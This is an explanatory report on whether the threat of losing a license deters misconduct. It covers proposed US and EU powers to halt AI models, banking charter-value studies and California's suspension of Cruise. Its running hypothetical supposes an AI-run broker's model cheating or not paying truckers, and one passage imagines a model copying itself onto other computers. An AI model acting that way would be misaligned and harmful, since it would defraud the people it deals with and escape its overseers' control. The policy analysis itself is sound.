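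Critics also objected to how the draft treats the outside evaluators who would check the models. These evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, pointed out that they could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry" about the draft. Anthropic called the wording of the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite that part. As Stanciuc reports it, that promise does not cover the requirement to go to court.

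Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating another bill since at least September. They had published no text, but aides told Reuters that it would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company that objected would therefore have to bring the case itself.

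### Stopping a model before an emergency

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let officials act earlier. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues note that officials could require a company to keep meaningful human oversight of its research, which would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI development. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

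The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability may affect AI-run firms more than the blocking powers do. If Larkfield's rented model stopped paying truckers without being told to, the truckers might be able to sue the model's developer. The developer would then have a financial reason to watch for such conduct and to cancel Larkfield's API credential if it found any.

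In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. The waiting period would apply to careful and reckless laboratories alike, so it could allow time for testing but would not punish anyone.

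Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may already request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and accept binding promises instead. The article allows withdrawal where it is "necessary and appropriate," without specifying whether the reason must be a broken rule or a dangerous model, so either could apparently lead to it. The provider would lose the European market for that model but could go on selling its others.

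| Power | What officials must show | What stops | Must the company have done wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren–Graham bill, 2023 | Repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct, with significant harm and no remedy | The whole company, in the United States | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | A model, wholly or partly | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Imminent catastrophic risk | A model and others derived from it | No |
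| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic harm, proved to a court | A model | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft, 2026 | Unacceptable danger | A model's release | No |
| EU AI Act | That withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | A model, in the European Union | Not necessarily |

### Danger and misconduct

A regulator could withdraw permission because a model is dangerous or because its developer broke the rules. If danger were the only trigger, the regulator could stop a new model that turns out to help amateurs make a deadly virus, even if the laboratory had followed every rule, but could not act against a laboratory that lied to its auditors about a model that happens to be harmless. Making misconduct the only trigger would reverse both outcomes.

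Only the second kind of power is a form of punishment. The threat of losing permission deters misconduct if a firm expects to keep its permission when it behaves well and lose it when it behaves badly. A firm has less reason to be honest if it might lose a model through bad luck and could keep it while lying. Halting the virus model, which is incapacitation in the terms used earlier, is still right because the public needs protection whether or not anyone is to blame.

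A danger-based power does have some deterrent effect. A laboratory can often make a model safer by adding safeguards or securing it against theft, and the prospect of a halt gives it a reason to do so. But it also gives the laboratory a reason to avoid finding out about dangers, or to hide them, because officials cannot act on a risk they have not heard of. The July FRONTIER Act reserves the halt for danger and tries to deter concealment in other ways. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to. The largest would also have to hire an outside auditor. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

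The power to stop a model in an emergency and the power to close a company permanently would be hard to merge because they need different procedures. The two-year process in the Warren–Graham bill would be too slow to stop a model that was copying itself onto other computers. A provisional order based on a preliminary judgment can stop such a model, and it can rest on thin evidence partly because it expires. It would be reckless to close a company permanently on the same basis.

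An AI-run firm may make this problem harder. If Larkfield's AI starts cheating truckers because of a flaw in its training, that is misconduct by the firm and also a sign that the model may be dangerous elsewhere. Revoking Larkfield's permit would stop only that broker. Officials would need to halt or correct the model to protect truckers who deal with its other users. None of the emergency powers in the American bills seems to cover a fault that causes many small losses.

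### One model or the whole company

The size of the loss matters, as well as what triggers it. Suppose a laboratory makes a profit of $10 billion a year, including $3 billion from its best model. A 90-day halt to that model would cost it about $740 million, or less if some customers switched to its other models. Losing the right to operate would cost it all its future profits. If $1 of steady annual profit is worth $10 today, those profits are worth $100 billion, about 135 times the cost of the halt.

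If the laboratory could gain $2 billion by hiding a failed safety test, a 90-day halt would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. A one-in-ten chance of losing the whole business would deter it, because the expected loss is $10 billion. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of a halt, because the order might be renewed and customers might not come back.

The difference is even greater for a firm like Larkfield, which could rent another model after a halt but could not legally trade without its broker's permit.

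### Losing a privilege and staying open

A developer could also lose legal protection rather than permission to operate. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorize private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. The private bodies would audit developers and could withdraw certification from any that fell short of the standards, and the government could withdraw its authorization from a private body that did its job badly. A developer that lost its certificate could keep selling its models, but people harmed by its customers' misuse could sue it again.

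The strength of this penalty depends on how much a developer values protection from lawsuits. A developer that expects to pay $500 million a year in damages and legal fees would work hard to keep its certificate. One that expects to win every case, or to face none, would hardly miss it and might never apply. The penalty also wouldn't mean much to a firm with few assets, because there is little point in suing a company that cannot pay. Larkfield owns almost nothing, so the threat of losing this protection would do little to deter it.

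Ball's proposal is for developers, though, and its effect on AI-run firms would be indirect and not entirely good. If Larkfield's owner told the AI to cheat truckers, that would be misuse by a customer, and a certified laboratory would be protected. The laboratory would therefore have less reason to monitor Larkfield, unless the private body's standards required it to. The SAFE AI Act draft would instead add to developers' liability. The two could coexist, since Ball's protection covers misuse by customers and the draft covers actions that nobody intended. But when an AI runs the firm, it may be hard to tell which has happened.

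As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed a similar bargain. The state attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI developers, and could revoke those designations. Certification would help a developer defend itself against injury claims. By 2026 the bill had become a measure on independent auditors, so its original terms illustrate the idea better than they describe California law.

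Under the July FRONTIER Act, too, the revocable license belongs to the auditor. The Department of Commerce would have to revoke it if the auditor's plan for assessing developers was misleading, if the auditor lost its independence from the industry, or if its methods became obsolete. It would also have to revoke the license if models the auditor had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless the auditor had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Licensed auditors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over such catastrophes, so the license is the main thing they have to lose. A developer whose auditor lost its license would have to hire another or risk fines of up to $1 million a day, but it would keep its models and its right to do business.

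## How does the threat of losing a license deter misconduct?

The threat of revocation deters a firm when the license is worth so much that even a modest chance of losing it outweighs the gain from cheating. Economists have developed versions of this rule since the 1970s, but they wrote about officials, shops and banks run by people, so applying it to an AI-run firm is an inference. The rule assumes that whoever runs the firm wants to maximize profit, takes future profit into account, and places no value on honesty for its own sake. An AI manager may not fit that description.

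### The deterrence condition

Suppose Larkfield Freight earns $12 million a year as a broker. Without its permit, it could still earn $2 million a year selling freight-pricing software, which doesn't require one. The permit is therefore worth π = $10 million a year to Larkfield.

Money that arrives later is worth less today. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of a dollar that arrives in a year. If δ is 0.9, next year's $10 million is worth $9 million now, the following year's is worth $8.1 million, and so on. The sum of all these amounts is the franchise value, V:

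V = δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ / (1 − δ)

For Larkfield, V is $9 million divided by 0.1, or $90 million. It excludes this year's profit because, in this simple version, a broker that cheats keeps its permit until the end of the year.

Let G be everything Larkfield could gain this year by cheating truckers, minus whatever it would have to pay back. Let p be the probability that the licensing agency, FMCSA, both detects the cheating and revokes the permit. If the agency detects half of such frauds and revokes the permit in 60 percent of the cases it detects, p is 0.3.

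If Larkfield stays honest, it has this year's profit and its franchise value, π + V. If it cheats, it has π + G and keeps its franchise value with probability 1 − p. Honesty pays at least as well when

π + V ≥ π + G + (1 − p)V, which simplifies to G ≤ pV.

When p is 0.3, the threat of losing a license deters misconduct that would gain a firm up to $27 million. That is about 29 times the $925,000 that Larkfield could keep on an ordinary day by not paying the truckers it owes.

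A broker that gets away with cheating could do it again the next year, so the condition also has to rule out cheating as a way of life. Let W be the value of cheating every year until FMCSA revokes the permit. Larkfield collects π + G now and, with probability 1 − p, starts next year in the same position:

W = π + G + δ(1 − p)W, so W = (π + G) / (1 − δ(1 − p))

Permanent honesty is worth π / (1 − δ). Requiring W to be no more than this gives G ≤ pV again. At the limit, where G is $27 million, W is $37 million divided by 0.37, or $100 million, which equals the value of permanent honesty. Above the limit, a firm that cheats once has no reason to reform. If Larkfield could gain $40 million a year, cheating once and then operating honestly would be worth $113 million, while cheating until the agency stopped it would be worth $135 million.

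All this assumes that an honest firm never loses its license. Suppose instead that, because of FMCSA's mistakes, an honest Larkfield had a one-in-ten chance of losing its permit each year. The permit would be worth less because of that risk, and honesty would reduce the yearly chance of losing it only from 30 percent to 10 percent. The largest gain from misconduct that the threat could outweigh would fall from $27 million to about $9.5 million. Similarly, Stigler (1974) argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect.

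### When the firm has less to lose

The $27 million limit also depends on Larkfield expecting to earn the same profit indefinitely. If Larkfield expects otherwise, the limit is much lower, even with the same chance of revocation.

| Larkfield's prospects | What revocation would cost it | Largest gain deterred (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady profits with no end in sight | $9 million + $8.1 million + … = $90 million | $27 million |
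| Two more years of business, then closure | $9 million + $8.1 million = $17.1 million | About $5.1 million |
| Profits that halve each year | $4.5 million + $2 million + … = about $8.2 million | About $2.5 million |
| Re-entry after three months, at a cost of $1 million | $2.5 million in lost profit + $1 million = $3.5 million | About $1 million |

If Larkfield is going to close in two years, the limit falls as the date approaches, to $2.7 million with one more year to go and zero in the final year. This endgame problem can spread backward in time. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies firms whose customers punish cheating by going elsewhere. If everyone knows a firm's last year, customers expect it to cheat then and refuse to pay for anything better than the minimum quality. The firm then expects no profit in that year, so it has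 nothing to lose by cheating in the year before, and so on back to the present.

Truckers who knew Larkfield's closing date could likewise demand payment up front in the final year, or refuse its loads. The $5.1 million in the table assumes that they don't know the date. An uncertain closing date weakens the threat less than a known one. If Larkfield had a 10 percent chance each year of closing for an unrelated reason, its franchise value would be about $43 million, and the threat would still deter gains of up to about $13 million. Klein and Leffler also found that the prospect of future sales can keep firms honest when customers know that a firm will close someday but don't know when.

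If Larkfield's profits were about to halve every year, its accounts this year would still show the same $10 million as in the steady case, but the threat of losing its license would deter it less than a tenth as much. To judge which firms are likely to cheat, a regulator therefore has to consider their future profits, which are harder to observe than last year's.

Re-entry weakens deterrence the most of the three. If Larkfield's owner can reopen under a new name within three months, revocation amounts to a short suspension and a $1 million fee. The limit is then barely above the $925,000 that Larkfield could keep on an ordinary day. If p fell from 0.3 to 0.25, the theft would be profitable. Klein and Leffler exclude this case by assuming that a firm that has lost its customers cannot start again in the same industry under another name. How easily an AI-run firm could re-enter depends largely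 on whose name is on the license.

### Where the idea comes from

The deterrence condition, G ≤ pV, is older than its use for licenses. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, suggested that one way to deter bribery is to monitor officials and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that an official who takes a bribe risks losing a good job. The condition can be rewritten as V ≥ G/p, which shows how much better the job must be than the official's next best choice. If an official can take a $10,000 bribe with a one-in-five chance of dismissal, the job must be worth at least $50,000 more than that alternative.

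The high pay need not cost taxpayers anything, because the government can recover it through an entrance fee. An official who pays $50,000 for a job worth $50,000 more than the alternatives ends up no richer than anyone else. But after paying the fee, the official still risks losing the $50,000 by taking a bribe.

Klein and Leffler showed that something similar can happen without a government to punish firms. In their model, buyers cannot check a product's quality before they pay, and no court enforces the seller's promises. But buyers talk to each other, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. This keeps firms honest only if the price is far enough above the cost of production, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra that customers pay to "protection money." If competition has pushed the price down to cost, a firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing when they stop.

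High prices attract new firms, but these firms cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers would assume that a low price meant bad quality. They compete instead by spending on things like signs, logos and advertising, until this spending has used up the extra profit from high prices. A firm cannot recover the money if its customers leave, so the investment gives it a reason to keep quality high. A business can therefore have a lot to lose even if its profits, after subtracting what it spent to get established, have never been unusually high.

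Equipment that is hard to resell gives a firm something to lose, in Klein and Leffler's account, but a machine on a short lease does not. Larkfield rents nearly everything it uses, so almost all it can lose is its future business.

The model also shows why $925,000 may underestimate what Larkfield could steal. A firm that has decided to cheat sells as much as it can before its customers find out. Larkfield could book every load that truckers would accept for a few weeks and then pay for none of them. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5 percent, some price is high enough to prevent cheating as long as the cheating firm's extra output is no more than 20 times its honest output. Few human-run businesses could expand that fast. Software that can negotiate thousands of loads at once might come closer, though it would still need truckers willing to carry them.

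Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, applied the idea to an actual license, the bank charter. Deposit insurance lets a bank gamble with other people's money, because the owners keep any profit and the insurer repays the depositors if the gamble fails. Marcus pointed out that an insolvent bank also loses its charter, and that fear of this can make a bank extremely cautious, whereas the standard view was that insured banks would take as much risk as they could. Gambling becomes more attractive as the charter's value falls. Marcus warned that the deregulation then under way in American banking could cause more insolvencies, because it let in competitors and so made charters less valuable.

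Marcus took the charter's value as given. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, derived it from the bank's own future profits, and found that the threat of closure has no effect under perfect competition, because the charter is then worth nothing. Suarez also found that a bank stays safe while its charter is worth enough, then switches abruptly to taking large risks. Small changes in the market or the rules can therefore accumulate harmlessly for years before many banks get into trouble at once. The same could happen with AI-run brokers, especially if many of them used the same model and it led them all to switch in the same week.

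### Profits, bonds and fees

The banking model closest to the condition above is in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000). Each year a bank chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble that is worse on average but pays more if it succeeds. The regulator cannot see which the bank chose. At the end of the year it inspects the bank's accounts and revokes the franchise if the bank cannot repay its depositors.

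The bank invests prudently if the extra profit it expects from gambling this year is no more than the franchise value multiplied by the chance that the gamble fails. This is G ≤ pV, where p is now the chance of failure instead of the chance of detection. A bank with Larkfield's franchise value of $90 million would take a gamble that fails three times in ten only if it expected more than $27 million in extra profit. But the bank regulator has an easier job than FMCSA, because a failed gamble leaves a shortfall in the bank's accounts, while someone has to catch a broker that cheats.

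The paper's main subject is whether regulators can get the same result by making banks put up more of their own money (capital). The owners lose this money if the gamble fails, which encourages prudence. But capital is expensive to hold, so the requirement lowers the bank's profits in every future year and makes the franchise less valuable. Hellmann and colleagues find that for banks that care enough about the future, the loss of franchise value matters more, so a higher capital requirement makes gambling more tempting.

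Larkfield's bond, currently $75,000, could have the same two effects. Suppose the law required a $10 million bond, and Larkfield forfeited all of it if it lost its permit for cheating. If tying up the money costs 3 percent a year, annual profit falls by $300,000 and franchise value by $2.7 million. With the bond included, Larkfield has $97.3 million to lose, and the limit on what the threat deters rises from $27 million to about $29 million. If tying up the money costs 15 percent a year, franchise value falls by $13.5 million, which is more than the bond adds, and the limit drops to about $26 million.

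Hellmann and colleagues would therefore combine capital requirements with a ceiling on the interest that banks may pay depositors. The ceiling raises banks' profits at the depositors' expense, which gives banks more to lose. If new banks could enter cheaply and compete those profits away, the government could charge a license fee to bring the total cost of entry up to the value of the franchise. The fee serves the same purpose as Becker and Stigler's entrance fee. A firm pays it once, so unlike a bond it doesn't reduce profits in later years.

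When owners can sell their licenses, the market price shows what a license is worth. Many large American cities have limited the number of taxis and let owners trade the permits, called medallions. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, explains that the price of a medallion includes all the future profit that buyers expect from it. A driver who has paid full price earns only a normal return, but would lose the whole investment if the city revoked the medallion. Trading can weaken this deterrent, because an owner who saw revocation coming could sell first unless the city blocked the sale. Most licenses have no market price, so economists have to estimate their value. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, describe the value of a bank's license, or charter, as the difference between the bank's stock market value and the value in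 its accounts.

### Why revocation can work where a fine fails

A fine is the more usual punishment for a company, and a court can adjust it to the offense. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how people and firms behave when they could not pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 of liability exactly like one that would bring $30,000. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric company with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would not have to pay for most of that damage. Shavell shows that when firms are liable for all the harm they cause, a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

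Larkfield could easily be such a firm. Suppose its owner withdraws the profits every month and leaves $500,000 in the company's account. A 30 percent chance of a $50 million fine would be an expected loss of $15 million if Larkfield could pay in full. Because it can pay only $500,000, the expected loss is $150,000, and keeping the truckers' $925,000 is well worth the risk. Insurance won't solve the problem unless the law requires it, because a firm with $30,000 that bought $100,000 of coverage would spend 70 percent of its premium on losses it would never have had to bear. Shavell (2005) later examined rules that require firms to have a minimum of assets or insurance, and the broker's bond is a small requirement of this kind.

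Revocation can take away income the company has not yet earned. Larkfield's future commissions are worth $90 million to its owner. No court could seize them today, but a 30 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of $27 million, many times the $925,000.

The contrast with fines is less sharp than it looks from these numbers. If Larkfield had to pay its fine to keep trading, the owner would put in new money to save a business worth $90 million, so even a large fine would hurt, but only because the alternative was closure. If the owner could abandon the company and its debts and carry on the same business through another one, the owner would again lose no more than the $500,000 to the fine. Revocation also destroys the franchise value and pays nobody, whereas a fine or a bond can compensate the unpaid truckers.

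### Harms too large to deter

Larkfield cannot lose more than its franchise value through revocation, however much harm the firm causes. Suppose it could make an extra $40 million a year by sending explosive chemicals with truckers whose safety records it had not checked, and that a crash could do $1 billion of damage. With a 30 percent chance of revocation, the expected penalty would be $27 million, so Larkfield would take the business. The penalty would be the same if the crash could do $10 billion of damage. Larkfield would be in much the same position as Shavell's electric company, except that its losses would be limited to its franchise value rather than its assets.

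The regulator can still raise the chance of detection, p. Doubling it to 0.6 would double the limit to $54 million, and Larkfield would refuse the chemicals. But even certain detection would not deter a gain of more than $90 million.

This ceiling also prevents regulators from saving money by inspecting less and punishing more. Expected punishment is roughly the penalty times the chance of receiving it, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance deters about as much as a certain fine of $100. In theory, the cheapest way to enforce a law is to catch very few offenders and punish them enormously. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why employers do not do this. A company could take a large deposit from each worker, confiscate it for stealing and do little to look for thieves, but real companies spend heavily on supervisors, guards and audits.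 They concluded that the most plausible reasons are that the law restricts such penalties and that harsh ones damage morale. An employer whose penalties are limited has to watch more closely, and so does a licensing agency, because it cannot take more than V.

Dickens and colleagues add that workers have good reason to distrust whoever holds the deposit. Even if a confiscated deposit went to charity, an employer could use the threat of confiscation to demand longer hours or lower pay. An official who could revoke permits at will could put similar pressure on Larkfield. If keeping the permit depended on doing favors for officials, Larkfield would have less reason to be honest with truckers.

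### After the firm has crossed the line

A penalty that is the same for every offense gives an offender no reason to stop at a small one. Stigler observes that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. The missing incentive, which economists call marginal deterrence, comes from adding punishment for each further or more serious offense.

Suppose Larkfield could commit up to ten separate frauds this year, each worth $10 million and each with its own 30 percent chance of leading to revocation. One fraud would not pay, because the expected loss is $27 million. But FMCSA can revoke the permit only once, so each additional fraud adds less to the expected loss. The second raises the chance of revocation from 30 to 51 percent, which adds about $19 million, and the tenth adds only about $1 million. All ten together would bring in $100 million against an expected loss of about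 $87 million, so committing all ten would be profitable even though committing just one would not.

The incentive disappears once revocation is certain. If Larkfield's AI learns in April that FMCSA has proof of what it did in March, the firm will lose its franchise value whatever it does next. It then profits most by booking as many loads as it can and paying for none of them until someone stops it. A long notice period, like the one in the Warren–Graham bill, would make this worse. At that stage, only incapacitation, such as cutting off the firm's model, can protect truckers.

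Lighter penalties for lesser offenses would leave a firm some reason to stop cheating. Svorny lists modifying, suspending, and revoking licenses as licensing boards' main disciplinary tools. But a penalty that is too light won't deter the lesser offense. A three-month suspension would cost Larkfield $2.5 million, and at p = 0.3 it would deter gains of up to $750,000, which is not quite enough to protect the truckers' $925,000. A six-month suspension would cost about $5 million and deter gains of up to $1.5 million. It would also leave Larkfield with about $85 million of franchise value that it could lose if it kept cheating.

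## Has the fear of losing a license restrained firms in other industries?

Banks with valuable charters behaved more cautiously than other banks, at least in the 1980s and early 1990s, though some later studies find the opposite. There is much less evidence about licenses that governments take away as a punishment. The cases of the robotaxi company Cruise and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen show that losing permission to operate can put a firm out of business, but they provide little evidence that the fear of losing it keeps firms honest.

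Deterrence is hard to observe because a deterred firm carries on with its ordinary business. Researchers therefore compare firms that have a lot to lose with firms that have little.

### Banks with more to lose

Despite the temptation to gamble that Marcus described, American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years. In the 1980s, however, banks began failing at an average of almost 100 a year. Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) tested whether this was because growing competition had made bank charters less valuable, as Marcus had warned. The study, first circulated as a working paper (Keeley 1988), followed 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Those with more valuable charters held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that lenders thought them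 safer.

Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, extended the test to the years from 1986 to 1994, using more than 100 bank holding companies that held just under half of American banking assets. They estimated franchise value from stock prices. If the market values a bank's assets at $520 million and replacing them would cost $500 million, its franchise value is $20 million, or 4 percent of the replacement cost. They measured risk mainly by how much a company's stock price moved from week to week.

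A company with a franchise value of 5 percent of its assets was about 18 percent less risky than a similar company with no franchise value. The effect was slightly smaller, but still clear, when Demsetz and colleagues compared each company only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that a lasting trait, such as careful management, explains both the high value and the low risk. Companies with more to lose held more capital and spread their lending more evenly across loan types. They did not lend less or avoid business loans, perhaps because a bank cannot easily abandon its regular borrowers.

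The main weakness is that both measures depend on the stock price. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, points out that a stock usually becomes more volatile when it falls. Bad news could therefore make a bank look both less valuable and riskier, even if its managers had changed nothing. Demsetz and colleagues measured franchise value at the start of each year and risk during the year, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

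### The Texas property crash

Gan's own study of thrifts, savings institutions that mainly make home loans, comes closest to a natural experiment. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a new federal tax law made property a less attractive investment. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level. The crash wiped out the profits of many Texas thrifts, which had caused neither the fall in oil prices nor the change in tax law.

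A thrift in this position could limit its risks and wait for better times, or use insured deposits to gamble on a recovery. If banks switch abruptly between the two, as in Suarez's model, few thrifts should take a moderate amount of risk.

Gan treated direct investment in property and brokered deposits as signs that a thrift was gambling. A thrift would typically put a token sum, perhaps $1,000, into a partnership with a developer and then lend the partnership money for land and construction, so a small direct investment could indicate a large bet. Brokers collect deposits from savers around the country and place them with institutions that pay high interest, and a thrift paying high rates needs risky investments to cover the interest.

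| Average share of assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Rest of U.S., 1984 | Rest of U.S., 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment in property | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |

Both measures roughly doubled in Texas and hardly changed elsewhere. Texas thrifts also came to differ more from one another, as the theory predicts. The gap in direct property investment between thrifts at the 90th and 10th percentiles widened from 2.55 to 6.40 percentage points.

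To find out which thrifts had gambled, Gan estimated each thrift's franchise value from its situation before the crash, including its number of local competitors. City thrifts with lower franchise value were more likely to have increased their property investments, or to have failed, by 1987. The result for brokered deposits was in the same direction but weaker. Rural thrifts, which the crash hardly affected, showed no such pattern.

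Supervision explains little of the cautious thrifts' restraint. According to research that Gan cites, regulators did not examine most Texas thrifts at all between 1983 and 1985. The cautious thrifts held back even though nobody was checking, which is good evidence that a firm may protect a valuable business without supervision.

But valuable franchises were not randomly distributed among thrifts. Towns with many thrifts may also have had more reckless developers, which would have given thrifts more chances to gamble. Gan's estimates of franchise value were also rough. The number of competitors and the other local and business factors together explained only about 6 percent of the variation in city thrifts' profits in 1984.

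At most American banks, the fear of losing the charter seems to have outweighed the temptation to gamble with insured money. In *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, Park and Peristiani estimated how high a bank's chance of failure had to be before extra risk made its shareholders richer. For 1986 to 1992, a period of serious trouble in American banking, they put the threshold at about a 17 percent chance of failure within a year. Only about 3 percent of bank holding companies were above it.

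### When valuable banks take more risk

The relation between charter value and caution may depend on the state of the economy. *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives* (Saunders and Wilson, 2001) found that banks with high charter values held more capital during expansions. This was partly because investors expected these banks to grow and were willing to buy new shares in them. The relation could reverse in recessions. Researchers who study only expansions could therefore mistake easy access to capital for prudence.

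Saunders and Wilson also found that charter value may come from risky activities, which is a more basic problem for deterrence. Suppose Larkfield Freight's permit brings in $10 million a year, as in the earlier examples, but only because Larkfield breaks the rules by hiring truckers without checking their safety records. If it obeyed the rules, the permit would bring in $2 million a year, and its future profits would be worth $18 million instead of $90 million. A 30 percent chance of losing those honest profits would deter gains of up to $5.4 million, less than the $8 million a year Larkfield gains by breaking the rules. The permit's high value would be a sign of misconduct, and a regulator would be wrong to treat it as a reason to relax.

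The effect also seems to have faded. Furlong and Kwan studied American banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value restrained risk-taking strongly at first and more weakly later, although average charter values had risen substantially. They suggest that charter value mattered less by then because banks held much more capital and investors had begun to demand higher returns from risky banks.

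Researchers disagree about whether charter values fell before the 2008 financial crisis. Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011), in *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk*, think they did, and that the decline encouraged the risk-taking that led to the crisis. They think the rise in Tobin's Q, the usual stock market measure, during the 1990s was misleading because it is a poor guide to how much a charter is worth, though it can still help rank banks. If they are right, the crisis supports the theory that banks take fewer risks when they have a valuable charter to lose.

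Two newer studies reject the idea that banks with more to lose take less risk. *Bank Risk and Bank Rents* (DeNicolo’ and Zotova, 2022) examined 1,136 banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017. Among banks whose market value exceeded the book value of their assets, those valued more highly were more likely to become insolvent later. *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) found a similar pattern among American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, where higher franchise values predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency.

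These findings may partly reflect how researchers measure franchise value. Suppose two banks each have a market value 5 percent above the value of their assets. The first has loyal depositors who accept low interest, while investors value the second because they expect the government to rescue it. Only the first has a business worth protecting, and the second may be worth more if it takes more risk. But the usual measure, which compares market value with asset value, is the same for both. This problem probably got worse after 2008, when governments showed how far they would go to save large banks.

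De Nicolò's results don't depend only on this confusion, though. The 2025 paper separately estimates the extra profit banks make from charging high prices and the benefit they get from government guarantees. Both are associated with higher franchise values and higher operating costs, so a bank under little pressure may waste much of the money that was supposed to make it careful. De Nicolò's models still contain the incentive to protect a valuable franchise, but other forces can outweigh it. In the 2022 calculations, the theory's prediction held only when banks' extra profits were unrealistically high.

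The older studies are still good evidence that the incentive exists. The strongest evidence comes from Texas, where Gan measured risk from the thrifts' own choices rather than from stock prices. The newer studies show that a high valuation is an unreliable sign of good behavior. Deterrence depends on how much a firm would earn by obeying the rules, which is harder to measure than its valuation.

### Why a failed bank is different from a punished one

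All of these studies concern banks that lose their charters by becoming insolvent. Revocation for misconduct is probably a weaker threat at the same franchise value.

A bank's accounts show whether it is insolvent, but someone has to catch a broker that cheats, and the regulator must then prove the fraud and decide that it deserves the heaviest penalty. In the 1980s, regulators let even some insolvent thrifts keep their charters and stay open. Officials who hesitate to close an insolvent bank may well hesitate to revoke a profitable firm's license.

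When a bank fails, its owners lose the capital they put into it as well as its future profits. But a solvent firm that loses its license keeps its assets, which the owners can sell or use in another business.

Finally, a failed bank's customers usually keep their bank in some form. Demsetz and colleagues explain that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation typically looks for a buyer for the whole business, which preserves part of the franchise value for the new owner. The old owners still lose, so the threat of closure still deters them, with less harm to the public. When a regulator revokes a freight broker's permit, it doesn't look for a buyer, and the broker's shippers have to find another broker.

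### California suspends Cruise

The closest case to an AI-run business is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. People ran the company, but software made every driving decision in its driverless cars. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

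Cruise staff met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and did not mention the dragging. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, with immediate effect and no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension therefore both punished misconduct and protected the public from unsafe cars.

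Cruise stopped its driverless service in California at once, and two days later it did the same in the rest of the country, where California had no power over it. Within two months the chief executive had resigned, nine other senior managers had lost their jobs, and the company had laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later resumed some testing with human drivers, but it never got its California driverless permits back. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016.

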